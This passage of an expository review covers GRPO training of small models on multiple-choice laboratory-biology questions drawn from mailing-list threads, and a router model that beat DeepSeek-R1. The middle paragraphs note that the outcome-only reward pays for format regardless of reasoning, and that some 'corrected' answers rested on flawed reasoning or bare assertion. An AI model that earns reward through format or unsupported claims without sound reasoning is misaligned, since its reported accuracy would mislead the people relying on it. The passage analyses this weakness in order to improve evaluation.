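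Yin and colleagues used 2,671 of the questions to train several small models with GRPO and kept 661 for testing. An answer earned one point for following the required format, with an explanation before the answer, and two more for choosing the right option. Accuracy rose by more than 15% for models such as Qwen2.5-7B, and this training beat imitating the expert answers by more than 10%. They then trained another model to choose which of four trained models should answer each question. The combined system answered 81.1% of questions correctly, outperforming DeepSeek-R1.

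The results suggest that old discussions can provide cheap training data in a field with few labels. But the training uses outcome supervision, because the reward doesn't depend on what the explanation says. With five options, a model that guesses at random but formats its answer correctly earns an average of 1.4 points out of 3.

Yin and colleagues also read the model's answers to ten questions that it had got wrong before training and right afterwards. Some of the reasoning had improved, but in one case it was still flawed, and in another the model merely asserted that its choice was the best one in the context. Ten questions are too few to estimate how often correct answers come with poor reasoning, but Uesato and colleagues and Mang and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics.

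The dataset stores an expert explanation with each question, so a developer could use those explanations to grade a model's reasoning as well as its answer. The developer would need to check them first, because a confident reply on a mailing list can be wrong, and the filtering that Yin and colleagues describe does not include an experiment to confirm the advice. The questions also concern laboratory work, such as choosing an enzyme or delivering it into cells, so they would teach a model little about relatedness or LD scores.

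The original threads may be more valuable than the questions made from them. A scientist describes an odd result, others suggest causes, and sometimes she reports what happened when she changed the experiment. The thread shows someone noticing a problem and acting on it, but most of that is lost when it becomes a single question with five options. GeneBench-Pro's reviewers left a similar record for statistical genetics, with comments on each problem that led to particular corrections. But that record covers only 84 problems, and all but a few excerpts are private because Li and Ho restricted access to keep the problems from leaking.
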